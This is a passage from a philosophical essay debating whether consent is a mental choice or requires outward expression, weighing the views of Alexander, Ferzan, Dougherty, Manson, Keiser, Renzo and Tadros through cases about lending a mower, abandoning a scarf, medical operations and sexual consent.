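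This is probably the best of the four arguments, but it covers few people. It shows at most that someone who cannot express anything can consent without doing so. Supporters of an expression view could make an exception for such a person, perhaps by requiring people only to do what they can to indicate their consent. That exception would weaken their view, because it suggests that expression is a reasonable demand on those who can manage it and not part of what consent is. But it would not cover the owner who simply forgets to tell her neighbour that he can use the mower, since she was able to tell him.

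### The abandoned mower and the forgotten scarf

Alexander's argument from abandonment also involves a mower. As Dougherty quotes it, Jane is tired of her unreliable mower and leaves it in her driveway, intending never again to assert ownership of it. Alexander says she has now abandoned it, so if Jim takes it, he is not a thief and becomes its owner. If Jim thinks the mower is still hers, because she often leaves it in the driveway, he is culpable and has attempted theft, but he still hasn't stolen anything.

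The detail about Jane's habits is important. On an ordinary day the mower stands in the same place and still belongs to her, so only her decision distinguishes the day on which she gives it up. Ferzan thinks that a person can give up a bicycle in the same way, by choosing to leave it unclaimed. The argument then runs:

1. An owner can abandon her property by decision alone.
2. Consent, like abandonment, is a power to give up claims.
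3. So a person can consent by decision alone.

This has some intuitive force. If Jane can end her ownership of a mower by deciding to, it would be surprising if another owner could not let a neighbour use one for a morning in the same way.

Ferzan first concludes only that a power to change rights need not involve communication. She then argues that, because autonomy gives consent its point, consent is more like abandonment than like promising, which does need communication. Renzo objects that she also bases the power to promise on autonomy, so an appeal to autonomy can't explain why consent should resemble abandonment rather than promising. In his view, anyone who models consent on abandonment has already assumed that consent needs no expression.

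Dougherty disputes the first premise, that a decision is enough for abandonment. In his example, Harriet leaves her scarf at Ian's party. Ian sends her a message about it, and she doesn't reply. She decides the scarf isn't worth the journey and abandons it in her own mind. Later she thinks she is being lazy and writes to Ian to arrange a time to collect it.

Dougherty thinks Harriet is claiming her own scarf, not asking Ian for a present. But abandonment is final, so if her earlier decision had been enough to abandon the scarf, it would no longer have been hers, and she would have had no special claim to it when she wrote. The decision was therefore not enough, and she remained free to change her mind until she had outwardly indicated that decision.

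He also uses the example against Ferzan's claim that life would be "quite encumbered" if people could not give up their things by choice. Harriet has more control over the scarf if she can still reverse a decision she has told nobody about. She also would not need to announce that she was giving it up, because on the alternative Dougherty sketches, leaving the scarf unclaimed for long enough would itself indicate that she had abandoned it.

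A defender might answer that Harriet decided only not to fetch the scarf, which is less than deciding to give it up. That is a natural way to describe most people in her position, but it doesn't cover someone who did intend to give it up and changed her mind an hour later. It seems harsh to tell her that the scarf now belongs to nobody.

However, the example is not a direct counterexample to the mental-state view of *consent*. People can usually withdraw consent before anyone has acted on it. If the mower's owner silently decides at eight that her neighbour may use it, and silently changes her mind at nine, then on the mental-state view he had permission for an hour and lost it before he reached the shed. This is not as odd as Harriet losing her scarf. Dougherty's example removes the support that abandonment was supposed to give the mental-state view of consent, but it leaves open whether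 a choice is enough for consent.

The law of abandonment doesn't obviously support Alexander either. Ferzan herself notes that the legal system requires both an intention to abandon and an act of relinquishment, though she regards the second requirement as a precaution against problems of evidence. Dougherty calls this reading "tendentious" and thinks it simpler to say that the act is part of legal abandonment. We can't tell from the legal rule alone which of them is right, since the law might require an act as proof of intention even if abandonment consisted only of the intention.

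Dougherty makes the more far-reaching suggestion that the rules of abandonment may be conventional. It is hard to believe, for example, that before any society had settled the question, there was a right answer about who inherits from someone who dies without a will. Abandonment seems similar, because its rules are complicated, differ between land and other goods, and reflect considerations such as efficiency. If a society's conventions determine how people there abandon things, and those conventions require an act, then deciding to abandon something is not enough to abandon it.

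Dougherty then asks whether arguments about property can reveal much about consent in general. A society's statutes might settle whether a landowner has to do anything before strangers may walk across her fields, but many people find it implausible that their rights over their own bodies depend nearly as much on statute or custom. This is a reason for caution about every property example, including those that favour expression views. Ferzan, by contrast, accepts that some violations are vastly worse than trampling a lawn, but thinks that consent works the same way in both cases unless someone can show why it should not.

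Manson finds a different weakness in the analogy. When Jane abandons her mower, she gives up her claim against everyone, whereas consent is aimed at particular people and acts, and changes what those people have reason to do. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that consent needs expression, because a thought can be as specific as a sentence. Instead of abandoning the mower, Jane could silently decide to let her neighbour use it but not his brother. Manson needs the further claim that consent must be aimed at the other person's *recognition*, which requires a separate argument.

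Since abandonment is a doubtful example, even Ferzan's modest conclusion needs another one. Hurtig points out that a legislature can give someone a new right without his knowing, and that a man who secretly betrays his best friend may release the friend from the duties of friendship. But both cases involve an outward act. In Manson's example, which involves none, a woman loses her religious convictions without telling anyone, and a remark that would once have wronged her no longer does. She hasn't exercised a power, though, because she hasn't decided to release anyone from a duty.

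Forgiveness may be a better comparison. Renzo treats it as a power like consent and observes that people sometimes value being able to forgive the dead. A widow who forgives her late husband can't tell him so, and it would be strange to insist that she say it aloud. On Renzo's account, she also gives up any remaining claims against him. Someone who thinks forgiving is mainly letting go of resentment will find the comparison less persuasive, since a person can stop resenting a debt without cancelling it.

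## What the view says about acting on consent one does not know of

If a silent choice gives permission, a man can have permission that he has every reason to think he lacks. He may have it even after a clear refusal, as when a woman inwardly lets a suitor kiss her hand but tells him no because a wealthier suitor is watching. Manson holds that the man wrongs her if he kisses her hand anyway, because ignoring an explicit refusal fails to respect her power to decide who may touch her. Defenders of the mental-state view can answer that he is blameworthy but does not wrong her, and Manson agrees that the case is not conclusive.

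The case is also a flawed test. The woman refuses in order to keep the wealthy suitor interested, and a kiss in front of him would defeat that purpose. Anyone in her position would presumably mind being kissed at that moment, even if she would welcome a kiss five minutes later. If so, her inner choice doesn't cover this kiss, and the man wrongs her on the mental-state view too. Manson rules this out by stipulating that she still forgoes her objection, but the stipulation is hard to keep in mind, and some of the feeling that he wrongs her may come from doubting it.

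Alexander and colleagues offer a case without this flaw. Sue wants Sam to have sex with her, but she fears he will reject a lasting relationship if she shows that she wants it, so she gives him no encouragement and resists with some force. He continues, and she is pleased. In their view, Sam did not wrong Sue. But if he believed there was a significant risk that she was not consenting, he acted culpably, and a court might justly punish him, for instance for an attempt.

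The caveat matters because resistance is about the best evidence of unwillingness there is. When Sam has to decide what to do, his only evidence is that the woman is resisting him, and the mental-state view gives him no more reason to continue than any other view does. It differs from other views only in how it describes what he has done if he continues and she was in fact consenting.

In their other, milder case, Jane wants Jim to come to her pool party but would rather not invite him herself, so she asks Ken to do it. Ken tells Jim that he isn't welcome, but Jim comes anyway. Dougherty finds this an odd case to use against him, because Jane did express her decision when she spoke to Ken. He also never claimed that consent needs communication when the stakes are low. The case is a problem only for views on which Jane's request to Ken isn't consent.

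Both the mental-state view and its opponents can hold that an act is blameworthy even though it wrongs nobody. Someone who thinks that Jane's request was enough can say that Jim behaved badly without violating her rights. Manson says the same about a woman who leaves a note lending her motorbike to a friend. If the friend takes the bike without having seen the note, the friend is blameworthy but does not wrong the owner. The two sides disagree about whether a bare choice can give permission as the note does.

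### Four combinations of fact and belief

Alexander and colleagues sort such cases into four kinds, by whether the person was willing and whether the defendant believed she was. On the mental-state view, the owner's state of mind determines whether the neighbour who takes the mower wrongs her, and his belief about her willingness determines whether he is culpable.

If she is willing and he believes she is, he does nothing wrong and is not to blame. If she is willing but he thinks she isn't, he violates none of her rights but is still to blame, because he was ready to violate one. If she is unwilling and he believes she is willing, he wrongs her, but he is to blame only if he should have known better. If she is unwilling and he knows it, he wrongs her and is to blame.

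This scheme does not list separately whether she *said* anything, because on the mental-state view her words are only evidence of her state of mind. An expression view has to include it. The table includes it for a view that requires both an inner choice and an outward sign of that choice, the kind of view that Alexander and colleagues attribute to Dougherty. In the table, the neighbour always knows whether she has given him a sign.

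| The owner is | He believes she is | Mental-state view | Expression view, she has said yes | Expression view, she has said nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| willing | willing | No wrong, not culpable | No wrong, not culpable | Wrong, culpable |
| willing | unwilling | No wrong, culpable | No wrong, culpable | Wrong, culpable |
| unwilling | willing | Wrong, culpable only if careless | Wrong, culpable only if careless | Wrong, culpable |
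| unwilling | unwilling | Wrong, culpable | Wrong, culpable | Wrong, culpable |

If the owner has said yes, the two views agree in every row. (Views on which behaviour alone is enough for consent differ here about insincere agreement.) If she has said nothing, they differ in three of the four rows. A neighbour who rightly believes that she is willing is innocent on the state-of-mind view but a culpable wrongdoer on the other. One who wrongly believes that she is unwilling is culpable on both views, but only on the other view does he also wrong her. One who wrongly but reasonably believes that she is willing has an excuse on the state-of-mind view but not on the other, because he knows that she has given him no sign.

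The top row does not show a difficulty for the mental-state view. Suppose two men each take a neighbour's mower, believing without grounds that the owner won't mind. One owner has in fact agreed and the other hasn't. The men had the same evidence, drew the same conclusion and did the same thing, so if culpability depends on what a person believed or should have believed, they ought to be equally culpable. But Hurd counts a careless person as culpable for failing to infer that he *will* do wrong, and the man who had consent was not going to do wrong.

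The definition is easy to repair by counting as culpable anyone who ignores evidence that he is about to violate a right. Sam's case needs this repair too. Alexander and colleagues call him culpable if he *believed* there was a significant risk. Dougherty takes Sam to have believed that Sue was willing, and reads them as holding that such a man is not culpable at all. That can't be right if he is confident only because he ignored her resistance. Keiser notes that people may disregard evidence of unwillingness precisely because doing so benefits them. A defender of the mental-state view can and should say that a man who ignores such evidence is to blame even when he guesses correctly.

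### The shy couple and the knowing violation

Every entry in the last column of the table is the same, and Alexander and colleagues object to this. If the owner has said nothing, the expression view seems to treat a neighbour who takes her mower correctly believing she is happy to lend it the same way as one who takes it knowing she objects.

Alexander and colleagues make the objection about sex, where it is more serious. Dougherty thinks Sue's resistance weakens the objection, since many people would be content for the law to punish Sam, so he offers them a better example. Sid and Sara are both inexperienced and shy. Each intends to have sex if the other does too, and to make no complaint about it, but neither tries to communicate this. Sid assumes Sara would refuse if she were unwilling, and they have sex. Dougherty compares Sid with Tony, who has sex with Teresa although he knows she is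 unwilling. Neither woman has expressed consent, and both men know it. So Dougherty must apparently regard the two men as equally culpable, which Alexander and colleagues call "a quite problematic conclusion".

Dougherty accepts the first half of this. He says that not protesting is too ambiguous to count as consent, so Sid acts without consent and therefore impermissibly. But he denies that this makes Sid as culpable as Tony. An act is either permissible or not, but some impermissible acts are worse than others. A man who steals a pear and a man who murders someone both act impermissibly, but they are not equally culpable. Sid is culpable for a much smaller wrong than Tony is, because Tony also acted against the other person's will.

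The criminal law could reflect the difference in two ways. It could punish only Tony, just as it ignores many broken promises even though they wrong the promisee. Or it could create a grave offence of sex without willingness and a lesser offence of sex without expressed agreement. Dougherty doesn't choose between them because he thinks drafting laws takes more than philosophy.

Dougherty concedes that if Sid's offence is less serious than Tony's, then the absence of expressed consent is not enough for the gravest sexual offences. Those offences are distinguished by the absence of consent as the mental-state view understands it, namely willingness. He also points out an awkward consequence for campaigns that say both that consent is affirmative consent (consent that behaviour clearly indicates) and that sex without consent is rape. Together, the two slogans imply that Sid raped Sara. Anyone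 who wants to avoid this implication has to give up one of the slogans or use "consent" in a different sense in each.

The reply meets the objection, because a theory on which two acts are both wrong need not make them equally wrong. But the reply only makes it possible to claim that Sid wrongs Sara a little, and gives no reason to believe that he does. Sara wanted what happened and had decided not to complain, and Sid was right about her. On the expression view Sid isn't even mistaken about any fact, since he knows that she has given no sign. If he has made an error, it is about what consent requires, and Hurd, Alexander and Westen make it too, so blaming him for it seems harsh.

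Dougherty argues that we can't settle whether Sid acts permissibly by noting how much worse Tony is, because that comparison concerns badness, and the two views disagree about permissibility. He doesn't claim to have shown that Sid acts impermissibly. His argument seems right, but it does little to resolve the dispute.

Alexander and colleagues also raise a stranger case, in which the owner has decided to lend her mower and waves her neighbour towards the shed. He takes the wave for a greeting. He correctly believes that she is willing but mistakenly believes that she hasn't told him so, and he takes the mower. On the expression view, he has permission but is attempting to borrow the mower without it. Alexander and colleagues think that a similar verdict about sex would be even more problematic than the one about Sid. Dougherty answers that if consent has to be communicated, someone who thinks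 that it hasn't been is indeed trying to act without consent. He is right that the case adds nothing to the original disagreement, although few owners would feel that they had narrowly avoided a trespass.

### Whether the dispute is about a word

Some of the disagreement may come from the two senses of "permissible". Suppose a nurse trusts the label on a bottle of medicine and gives a dose to a patient, but the manufacturer has filled the bottle with something harmful. Her act is impermissible given the facts but permissible given her evidence. If the mental-state view is correct, the neighbour who takes a mower that its owner has secretly agreed to lend is in the reverse position, because his act is permissible given the facts but impermissible given his evidence.

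Ferzan, who uses the word in the first sense, says the choice makes no difference, because she thinks culpability is sufficient for punishment and the law should punish attempts as severely as completed crimes.

Could defenders of an expression view simply be using the word in the second sense? Keiser gives reasons to think that a theory of consent can't rest on the evidence-based sense. If what a person may do depended on his beliefs, then unwanted sex would be permissible whenever he was sincerely convinced that the other person wanted it, however irrational his conviction. If it depended on the evidence he had, then, as she reports the philosopher Michael Zimmerman arguing, he would have no obligation to look for more, and yet a person who might be about to violate someone's bodily integrity plainly ought to find out. (This objection is weaker than it looks. A man's existing evidence may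 tell him that he could easily be mistaken and that asking would cost him nothing, in which case asking is what his evidence supports.)

Her third and most important reason is that, in either version, the actor's state of mind or evidence determines what he may do. The owner can influence that by waving or shouting, but she doesn't decide it. Consent is supposed to be *her* power, so it has to change something about the facts.

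Manson's claim that the suitor wrongs the woman is also about her rights, not the man's evidence, so the disagreement over it is more than a choice of words. The difference affects what the man owes her. He should apologise for kissing her hand if that wronged her, but for being willing to ignore her if he was only culpable. It also affects what bystanders have reason to do. If the kiss violates a right, a sister who knows the woman's mind perfectly well has a reason to stop it that she would lack on the mental-state view.

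Suppose instead that the sister has told the suitor, truthfully, that the refusal is for show. He then has good evidence that the woman is willing and runs very little risk, so on the mental-state view he neither wrongs her nor deserves blame. Many people will still object to the kiss, and the objection is stronger in a medical case. A surgeon learns from a patient's diary that she has privately decided to allow an operation. When he asks her, she says no, but he trusts the diary and operates. Even if the diary is accurate and up to date, it is hard to accept that he has respected her authority over her body. People seem to have an interest in being able to keep others away by saying no, without anyone checking whether they mean it.

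A defender of the mental-state view can accommodate most of this. A deliberate refusal is normally a choice not to allow the act, so the patient who says no has usually replaced the decision in her diary with a new one, and the surgeon should assume that she has. The two views then differ only over someone who voices an objection she doesn't have and wouldn't mind if the other person ignored it. Sue is such a person, but there can't be many like her, and nobody could safely assume he had met one.

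### Whether taking the risk is itself a wrong

Keiser accepts the distinction between wronging and culpability, but she denies that it clears Sam of wronging Sue. She argues that running an unjustified risk of violating someone's rights can be a wrong in itself. Firing into a crowd is wrong even if every bullet misses, and so is blowing up a building without checking that it is empty. Even if Sue consented, Sam ran an unjustified risk of having sex with her without her consent.

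A critic might grant this but say that reckless people act wrongly without wronging anyone in particular. Keiser answers with a test from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. If someone breaks a duty he owes to a particular person, that person is entitled to blame him and hold him to account. Someone who points a partly loaded gun at a woman's head and pulls the trigger, without knowing which chamber holds the bullet, has done something *to her*, even if the chamber is empty. She has a complaint that a stranger who reads about it does not have. Keiser thinks that Sue has the same kind of complaint against Sam. The owner of the mower could make a much smaller complaint, that someone took it despite thinking the owner would mind.

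Keiser concludes from this that an inner choice does not always give permission, because a signal may also be needed to remove the duty not to run the risk. She calls her view "pluralism" because it holds that choices and signals each remove a different duty. Defenders of the mental-state view can reply that the duty about risk has nothing to do with consent, but Keiser thinks this begs the question. When the owner waves her neighbour towards the shed, the wave is something she does, it concerns a particular act, and it releases him from a duty he owed her, all of which are supposed to be true of consent.

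A reliable friend's report of the owner's decision can also remove this duty. It lowers the risk as much as the owner's wave does, though the owner has done nothing to release him from it. Keiser's own example of a long-term couple supports the same point. One partner wakes the other with a kiss, which the other inwardly accepts, and their history makes the risk low enough without any signal. If a friend's report or a couple's history can replace the signal, the signal seems to matter as evidence, as the mental-state view holds.

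Keiser's argument nonetheless shows that "Sam did not wrong Sue" is too strong. Defenders of the mental-state view can say only that he did not wrong her *by having sex with her without her consent*. Whether he wronged her by taking the risk depends on what people owe one another when they take risks in general, which the mental-state view does not address. This correction makes the view easier to accept, because it allows that Sue may have a complaint against him.

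### Acts justified by facts the actor does not know

A similar problem arises where nobody has consented. Suppose a man throws a brick through his neighbour's window out of spite. The room is filling with gas, and the fresh air saves a child asleep inside. If he had known about the gas, breaking the window would have been justified. He didn't know, but some say that the act was justified anyway and that he is culpable only for his spite. Others say that a fact can't justify him unless he acted because of it. The legal philosopher John Gardner held the second view, on the principle that "one should always act for some undefeated reason."

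Someone who agrees with Gardner about the window may also think that the owner's decision about the mower would have justified the neighbour only if he had known of it, which he didn't. Ferzan, a leading defender of the mental-state view of consent, thinks that an actor's mental state rarely affects whether an act is permissible. But she allows that self-defence may be an exception, because it may require the defender to know about the attack. So she accepts that some justifications may apply only to people who know about them.

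Whether the actor must know of the consent may depend on the act. According to Bergelson (2014), in *The meaning of consent*, visiting someone's home, having sex or taking someone's property is wrongful or regrettable only when the other person doesn't consent. If the other person is willing, the act needs no justification, so it doesn't matter whether the actor knew. An injury, however, is bad even for someone who agreed to it. Consent can help to justify inflicting it, but Ferzan reports that in Bergelson's view the person who inflicts it must also know of the justifying circumstances, and that this implicitly requires the consent to be expressed.

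On this account, the neighbour who uses the mower needs only the owner's silent agreement, but a surgeon who cuts into a patient needs to know that she has agreed. The surgeon plausibly does need to know, but it does not follow that the patient must express her agreement, since the surgeon might learn of it from her husband, or from a diary that she never meant anyone to read. Bergelson's reasoning supports a requirement that the actor know of the consent, which is weaker than a requirement that the person express it to him.

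It is also unclear which acts belong in which group. Wall (2019), in *Justifying and Excusing Sex*, disagrees with Bergelson about sex, arguing that sexual penetration is in itself a wrong that always needs justifying. On Wall's view, the other person's willingness is a good reason for the act, but the defendant must also have acted for that reason, and he can do so only if she has expressed her willingness. Her expression can also excuse a mistaken defendant by making his mistake reasonable. Greasley (2020), in *Sex, Reasons, Pro Tanto Wronging, and the Structure of Rape Liability*, sets out the difficulties of treating all penetrative sex as wrong in itself. One apparent implication is that penetration alone would be the conduct element of rape and consent would be only a defence.

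The mental-state view can accept much of this, because justifying an act is different from removing a duty. Ferzan observes that a boxer who agrees to be punched still ends up with a bloody nose, and that his opponent has to take this harm into account even though it violates no right. Similarly, the patient's silent choice may remove her claim against being cut, but the surgeon still needs a justification for the pain and the scar, and perhaps he has one only if he knows enough. If so, he could be unjustified in causing the harm even though he did not violate the right she waived.

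Renzo gives the actor's awareness a larger role. He distinguishes "full-blooded" consent, which requires that a person has made the inner choice and that the actor is responding to it, from "defective" consent, in which she has made the choice but the actor is paying no attention to it. With defective consent, the actor avoids the particular wrong of acting without consent but still owes her something, such as an apology, compensation or at least an explanation.

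His reason is that people want those who use their things to have permission, and also want them to hold back when they don't have it. The neighbour at the shed would have taken the mower whether its owner had decided to lend it or to refuse, so he acted in line with her decision only by luck. Ferzan would call his conduct disrespectful but treat that as a separate matter from consent, whereas Renzo thinks consent is partly meant to guide what other people do, and here it failed to. They agree that the neighbour had the owner's consent when he took the mower, and neither thinks his behaviour was beyond reproach.

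## The objection that consent must be addressed to someone

On the mental-state view, the mower's owner changed what her neighbour was free to do, even though he saw and heard nothing new. Alan Wertheimer doubted that anyone can do this. In a passage that Manson quotes in *Permissive consent*, Wertheimer says that to change a person's reasons for acting, someone else has to produce an outward token of consent. He finds it "hard to see how B's mental state – by itself – can do the job".

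This is too quick as a general claim about reasons. If a guest decides on her way to dinner to give up meat, her host now has a reason not to serve her any, though he won't learn of it until she arrives. She has changed a fact about herself that happens to bear on what he should serve, but she has not used any authority over him. Consent looks different, because the person who gives it is deciding what someone else may do. So a critic needs to show that nobody can use such a power without addressing the other person. Dougherty tries to show this by comparing consent with promising, and Manson by comparing it with giving orders.

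### Promising and consenting

Dougherty made the comparison in a 2015 article, *Yes Means Yes*. Smith (2024), in *Does morally valid consent require communication?*, sets out his argument in three steps:

1. Promising and consenting are mirror images. A promise creates a duty and consent removes one, but in both cases one person owes the duty to another. She can release him from it, he wrongs her in particular if he breaks it, and he then has to make amends to her.
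2. Promises need communication. People make promises so that others can rely on them and hold them to account. For this, both people have to believe that there was a promise, and each has to believe that the other believes it. Communication is the reliable way to produce this common belief.
3. Consent needs a common belief for the same reason. Consent lets people be intimate, operate on one another and share their belongings, and they can hold each other to account in these dealings only if both know whether there was consent. So consent needs communication too.

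The comparison between consent and promising is most persuasive when people do both at once. *Why Communication is Needed for Consent* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016) presents an example of Dougherty's in which Paula lets Tim use her car while she is away, and Tim agrees to water her plants. Dougherty thinks it would be odd if Tim had to say something to make his promise while Paula could give her permission without a word. It would be odd, but perhaps only because they are making a bargain. Paula is lending the car in return for the watering, so each has to hear from the other before the deal is made. If she were letting Tim use the car with nothing in return, her silence would seem much less strange.

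The argument from common belief shows only that people can't do much with consent that nobody knows about, not that there is no such consent. A will in a locked drawer is no use to the heirs until someone finds it, but it is still valid. And people can sometimes reach a common belief without telling each other anything. If a man has fed his neighbour's cat during every holiday for years, both may take it for granted that he will do so again. Dougherty himself holds that consent always needs public behaviour but needs communication only when the stakes are high. A surgeon has to hear from the patient, but a less explicit outward sign would presumably do for a mower.

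### Creating a duty and removing one

Alexander and colleagues think that Dougherty is "right about promises, but wrong about consent". According to Smith, their reason is that a promise obligates the person who makes it, whereas consent obligates nobody. For example, a neighbour who hears that he may use the mower doesn't have to use it.

Smith answers that consent does create an obligation. She takes from Seana Shiffrin the idea that someone who lets another person into her space becomes obliged not to complain that he is there. This is true, but it weakens the explanation only slightly, because on Alexander's definition consent is giving up that complaint. Smith does better when she tests the explanation on two other acts, releasing someone from a promise and withdrawing consent.

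| Act | What happens to the duty | Who has the duty | Does the act need communication, according to Alexander and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a promise | It begins | The person who promises | Yes |
| Releasing someone from a promise | It ends | The person who promised | Yes |
| Giving consent | It ends | The other person | No |
| Withdrawing consent | It returns | The other person | No |

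If acts needed communication because they create duties, the last column would read yes, no, no, yes. But Alexander and colleagues accept the ordinary view that a person must communicate to release someone from a promise, although release removes a duty, as consent does. They also hold that a person can withdraw consent silently, although withdrawal restores a duty. The explanation is odd even for promises, because the new duty falls on the promisor, who already knows about it. When an owner changes her mind about lending her mower, the duty falls on her neighbour, who doesn't know about it, so the case for requiring communication is stronger there.

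A defender of the mental-state view can argue that withdrawing consent creates no new duty. Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, argues that a rule favouring a person's present consent over her past consent serves her interest in flexibility and makes others less likely to misjudge whether she consents. On this rule, permission to use the mower is a provisional exception to the neighbour's standing duty not to use it. When the owner changes her mind, the exception lapses and the old duty resumes. Still, the neighbour may already be using the mower by then, and he has no way of knowing that he should stop.

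Release from a promise is a harder case for the defender, because in Hohfeld's terms both release and consent waive a claim. The defender should probably give up the ordinary view that release must be communicated. Suppose a man has promised to drive a friend to the airport. She books a taxi instead, decides that she no longer needs him and forgets to tell him. On the day, he can't be bothered to get up. He is to blame, but it isn't obvious that he has wronged her, since she had already decided to do without him.

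Someone who says this still has to explain why *making* a promise takes communication. Renzo mentions one possible explanation, which is that many philosophers think a promise doesn't bind until the other person accepts it, and she can't accept what she hasn't heard. They don't think consent needs acceptance, and release doesn't seem to need it either. This gives the defender a consistent position, though not the one Alexander and colleagues took. Renzo also complains that Dougherty assumes what he needs to prove, because anyone who doubts that consent works like promising will also doubt that people escape both kinds of duty in the same way.

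### Triggering a reason and giving one

Manson points out that the power to withdraw consent resembles the power to give orders, because both let a person put someone else under a duty at will. To explain how orders work, Manson borrows a distinction from the philosopher David Enoch.

Suppose two people are out walking, one of them holding an open umbrella, and the other remarks that the rain has stopped. The first now has a reason to close the umbrella, but only because there was never any point in holding it open in dry weather. Enoch calls this *triggering* a reason. It can happen by accident, since a stranger with an umbrella who overhears the remark gets the same reason to close it.

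When a colonel orders a soldier to attack, by contrast, the soldier has to attack because the colonel told him to. Enoch calls this *robust* reason-giving. On his account, the colonel intends to give the soldier a reason and communicates this intention. He also intends the soldier to recognise the intention and the soldier's reason to depend on that recognition.

Two of Manson's examples show why these intentions matter. In the first, a colonel accidentally sends his troops a message he had prepared, telling them to attack. He has not given an order, though the troops who obey aren't to blame. In the second, a dictator's son who has no military rank tells a soldier to attack a village, and the soldier obeys because he fears the father. The son has made a kind of threat rather than given an order, because he has triggered a reason the soldier already had, to avoid the dictator's anger.

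Manson extends the account from giving reasons to changing them. A colonel who calls off an attack removes a duty in the same way that he created it, by acting so that the soldiers recognise what he intends. Consent, in Manson's view, has the same structure. When the owner waves her neighbour towards the shed, she intends to remove his reason for leaving the mower alone, and she intends this to happen through his recognising that she intends it. Nothing much depends on the wave itself. She could have nodded or thrown him the key, as long as he was in a position to understand. The argument against the mental-state view then goes as follows:

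1. A person who consents changes someone else's reasons robustly, and not by triggering them.
2. To do this, she has to act with the aim that he recognise what she is doing.
3. She can't pursue this aim through a purely mental act, because he has no way of recognising one.
4. So nobody can consent in the mind alone.

On this account, the owner who has silently decided to lend her mower has made up her mind to consent but hasn't yet done it. She is like a colonel who has decided to attack but hasn't yet said so. Manson holds that a nod is the act of consent, and also rejects any view on which it merely *signals* a choice the person has already made, even if the view requires the nod. Manson adds that people write "I hereby consent", which would be a strange way to report a decision they had already made. That may be so, but people often make up their minds as they sign.

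To support the first premise, Manson describes a surgeon who receives a patient's signed consent form, thanks her, and says he will take it into account when he considers whether he may operate. He fails to understand that she was settling the matter, not giving him information to weigh. A defender of the mental-state view can agree, because on that view the patient also settles the matter, by choosing. The surgeon's mistake is to treat her choice as one consideration among several, and he would be making the same mistake if he had learned of her choice from her husband.

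### Changing a reason that nobody knows about

A more direct answer to Wertheimer distinguishes two kinds of reason. A person's *objective* reasons depend on the facts, and his *subjective* reasons depend on what he believes or has evidence for. The host whose guest had just given up meat had an objective reason not to serve the stew, but no subjective one. Perhaps the owner's silent decision likewise changes her neighbour's objective reasons at once, but changes his subjective reasons only when he hears about it.

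Manson compares this picture to "Platonic moral bookkeeping", in which a person alters the moral score by thought alone, without aiming at anyone's recognition. The more serious response is that the distinction doesn't address the argument. An owner who consents out loud is also trying to change her neighbour's objective reasons, and the argument is about *how* she changes them. If she does it by thought alone, she can only trigger the change, as the guest did, by altering a fact that bears on what someone else should do. So a defender has to explain either why consent, unlike promises and orders, doesn't change reasons robustly, or how a purely mental act could change them robustly.

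The first of these explanations has some plausibility. Someone who gives an order wants the other person to obey it, which he can't do unless he hears it, but someone who consents need not want any response. The mower's owner may be glad if her neighbour never comes, and the parent in Renzo's security-camera example waives a claim without meaning to influence the son.

Calling off an order is harder to explain in this way. It requires no response from the soldiers either, but they seem to remain under orders until the colonel says otherwise. Armies, however, have formal rules about calling off orders, and the matter is less clear elsewhere. Suppose a father tells his son to tidy his room and then silently decides that it can wait. The boy, not knowing this, goes out to play. He was willing to disobey, but it is doubtful that he still has a duty to his father to tidy the room.

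### The unread note

Manson's theory requires the consenter to aim at recognition, but not to achieve it. In his example of the unread note, the friend who borrows the motorbike doesn't wrong its owner, because he had permission even though only the owner knew it. So some expression views also allow a kind of secret consent, though it takes more than a bare choice.

Some of the unease about silent consent therefore counts against Manson as well. Woodard doubts that anyone can justify what he did by appealing to consent that he didn't know about. She is criticising Dougherty's later book, *The Scope of Consent*, which requires a person to express her will in behaviour but doesn't require the other person to be aware of it. Dougherty holds there that consent matters because the recipient could appeal to it to justify himself to the person who gave it. The friend with the motorbike could point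 to the note only after he got back. If Woodard is right that this is too late, the note is no better a justification than a silent decision.

The example is also awkward for the details of Manson's account. The owner intends her friend's reasons to change *through* his recognising what she is doing, but they change even though he never recognises it. So even on Manson's theory, recognition can't be what changes them. The owner only has to aim at it. Manson would reply that performing an act is different from having others notice it. But if the friend's reasons can change without his noticing anything, Wertheimer's puzzle becomes why a hidden note can change them when a hidden thought can't, rather than how any hidden event could.

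The difference between them can become very small. Suppose the owner of the mower writes "help yourself" on a card for her neighbour, but the phone rings and she forgets to pin it to the shed door. On Manson's account she has probably not consented, because she has not put anything where he could find it. If she had pinned the card up and the wind had blown it away a moment later, she would have consented. Her neighbour knows equally little in both cases. Manson can fairly say that every theory has borderline cases, and that pinning up a card is a definite step which the owner may decide not to take. But it would be hard to persuade the neighbour that his permission to use the mower depended on whether she had pinned up the card.

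### Trying to communicate and getting through

Victor Tadros also requires an attempt to communicate in *Wrongs and Crimes* (2016), but for a different reason, which Dougherty explains in *On Wrongs and Crimes* (2018). Duties limit which options a person may consider. If the captain of a sinking ship has a duty to hold a fair lottery for the lifeboat, she may not treat rigging it in favour of her own child as an option. Consent lifts a limit of this kind from someone else, so Tadros thinks the consenter must intend to affect how that person deliberates. The consenter can't do this without communicating, and people can't intend what they believe to be impossible, so the consenter has to try to communicate.

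Dougherty answers that a person can try to change someone's duties without trying to influence that person's thinking. If Ferzan, who sincerely holds the mental-state view, has no time to call out to a man crossing her lawn, she can still try to consent by deciding that she doesn't mind. Tadros also finds it incoherent for someone to claim to consent while intending to keep her consent secret. Renzo replies that at most this shows that a person can't consent while she has that intention. That would not rule out consent by the owner who forgot to mention the mower, because the owner had no wish to hide anything.

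Tadros accepts the strange consequence that a woman who believes she is telepathic can consent by thought alone, because for her, thinking the message is an attempt to send it. A woman who knows that she can't communicate can't consent. Because the view allows consent by thought alone, Dougherty classifies it as a mental one, even though it nearly always requires some behaviour in practice. The consequence is hard to accept in the case of the paralysed patient who silently agrees to an operation. On his view, she hasn't consented if she understands her condition but has if she becomes convinced that the surgeon can hear her thoughts, and a delusion should not give her back the power to consent.

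Dougherty suggests another reading of the argument, on which duties are supposed to guide deliberation, so people ought to be able to find out which duties they have. An attempt to communicate consent usually helps with this, but a message that the other person receives helps even more. The argument therefore better supports a requirement of *uptake*, under which the other person must understand that consent is being given. Dougherty thinks that stopping at an attempt looks ad hoc. Tadros answers that the attempt already changes the facts to which the other person has reason to respond, whether or not that person notices. Defenders of the mental-state view say the same about the consenting person's choice.

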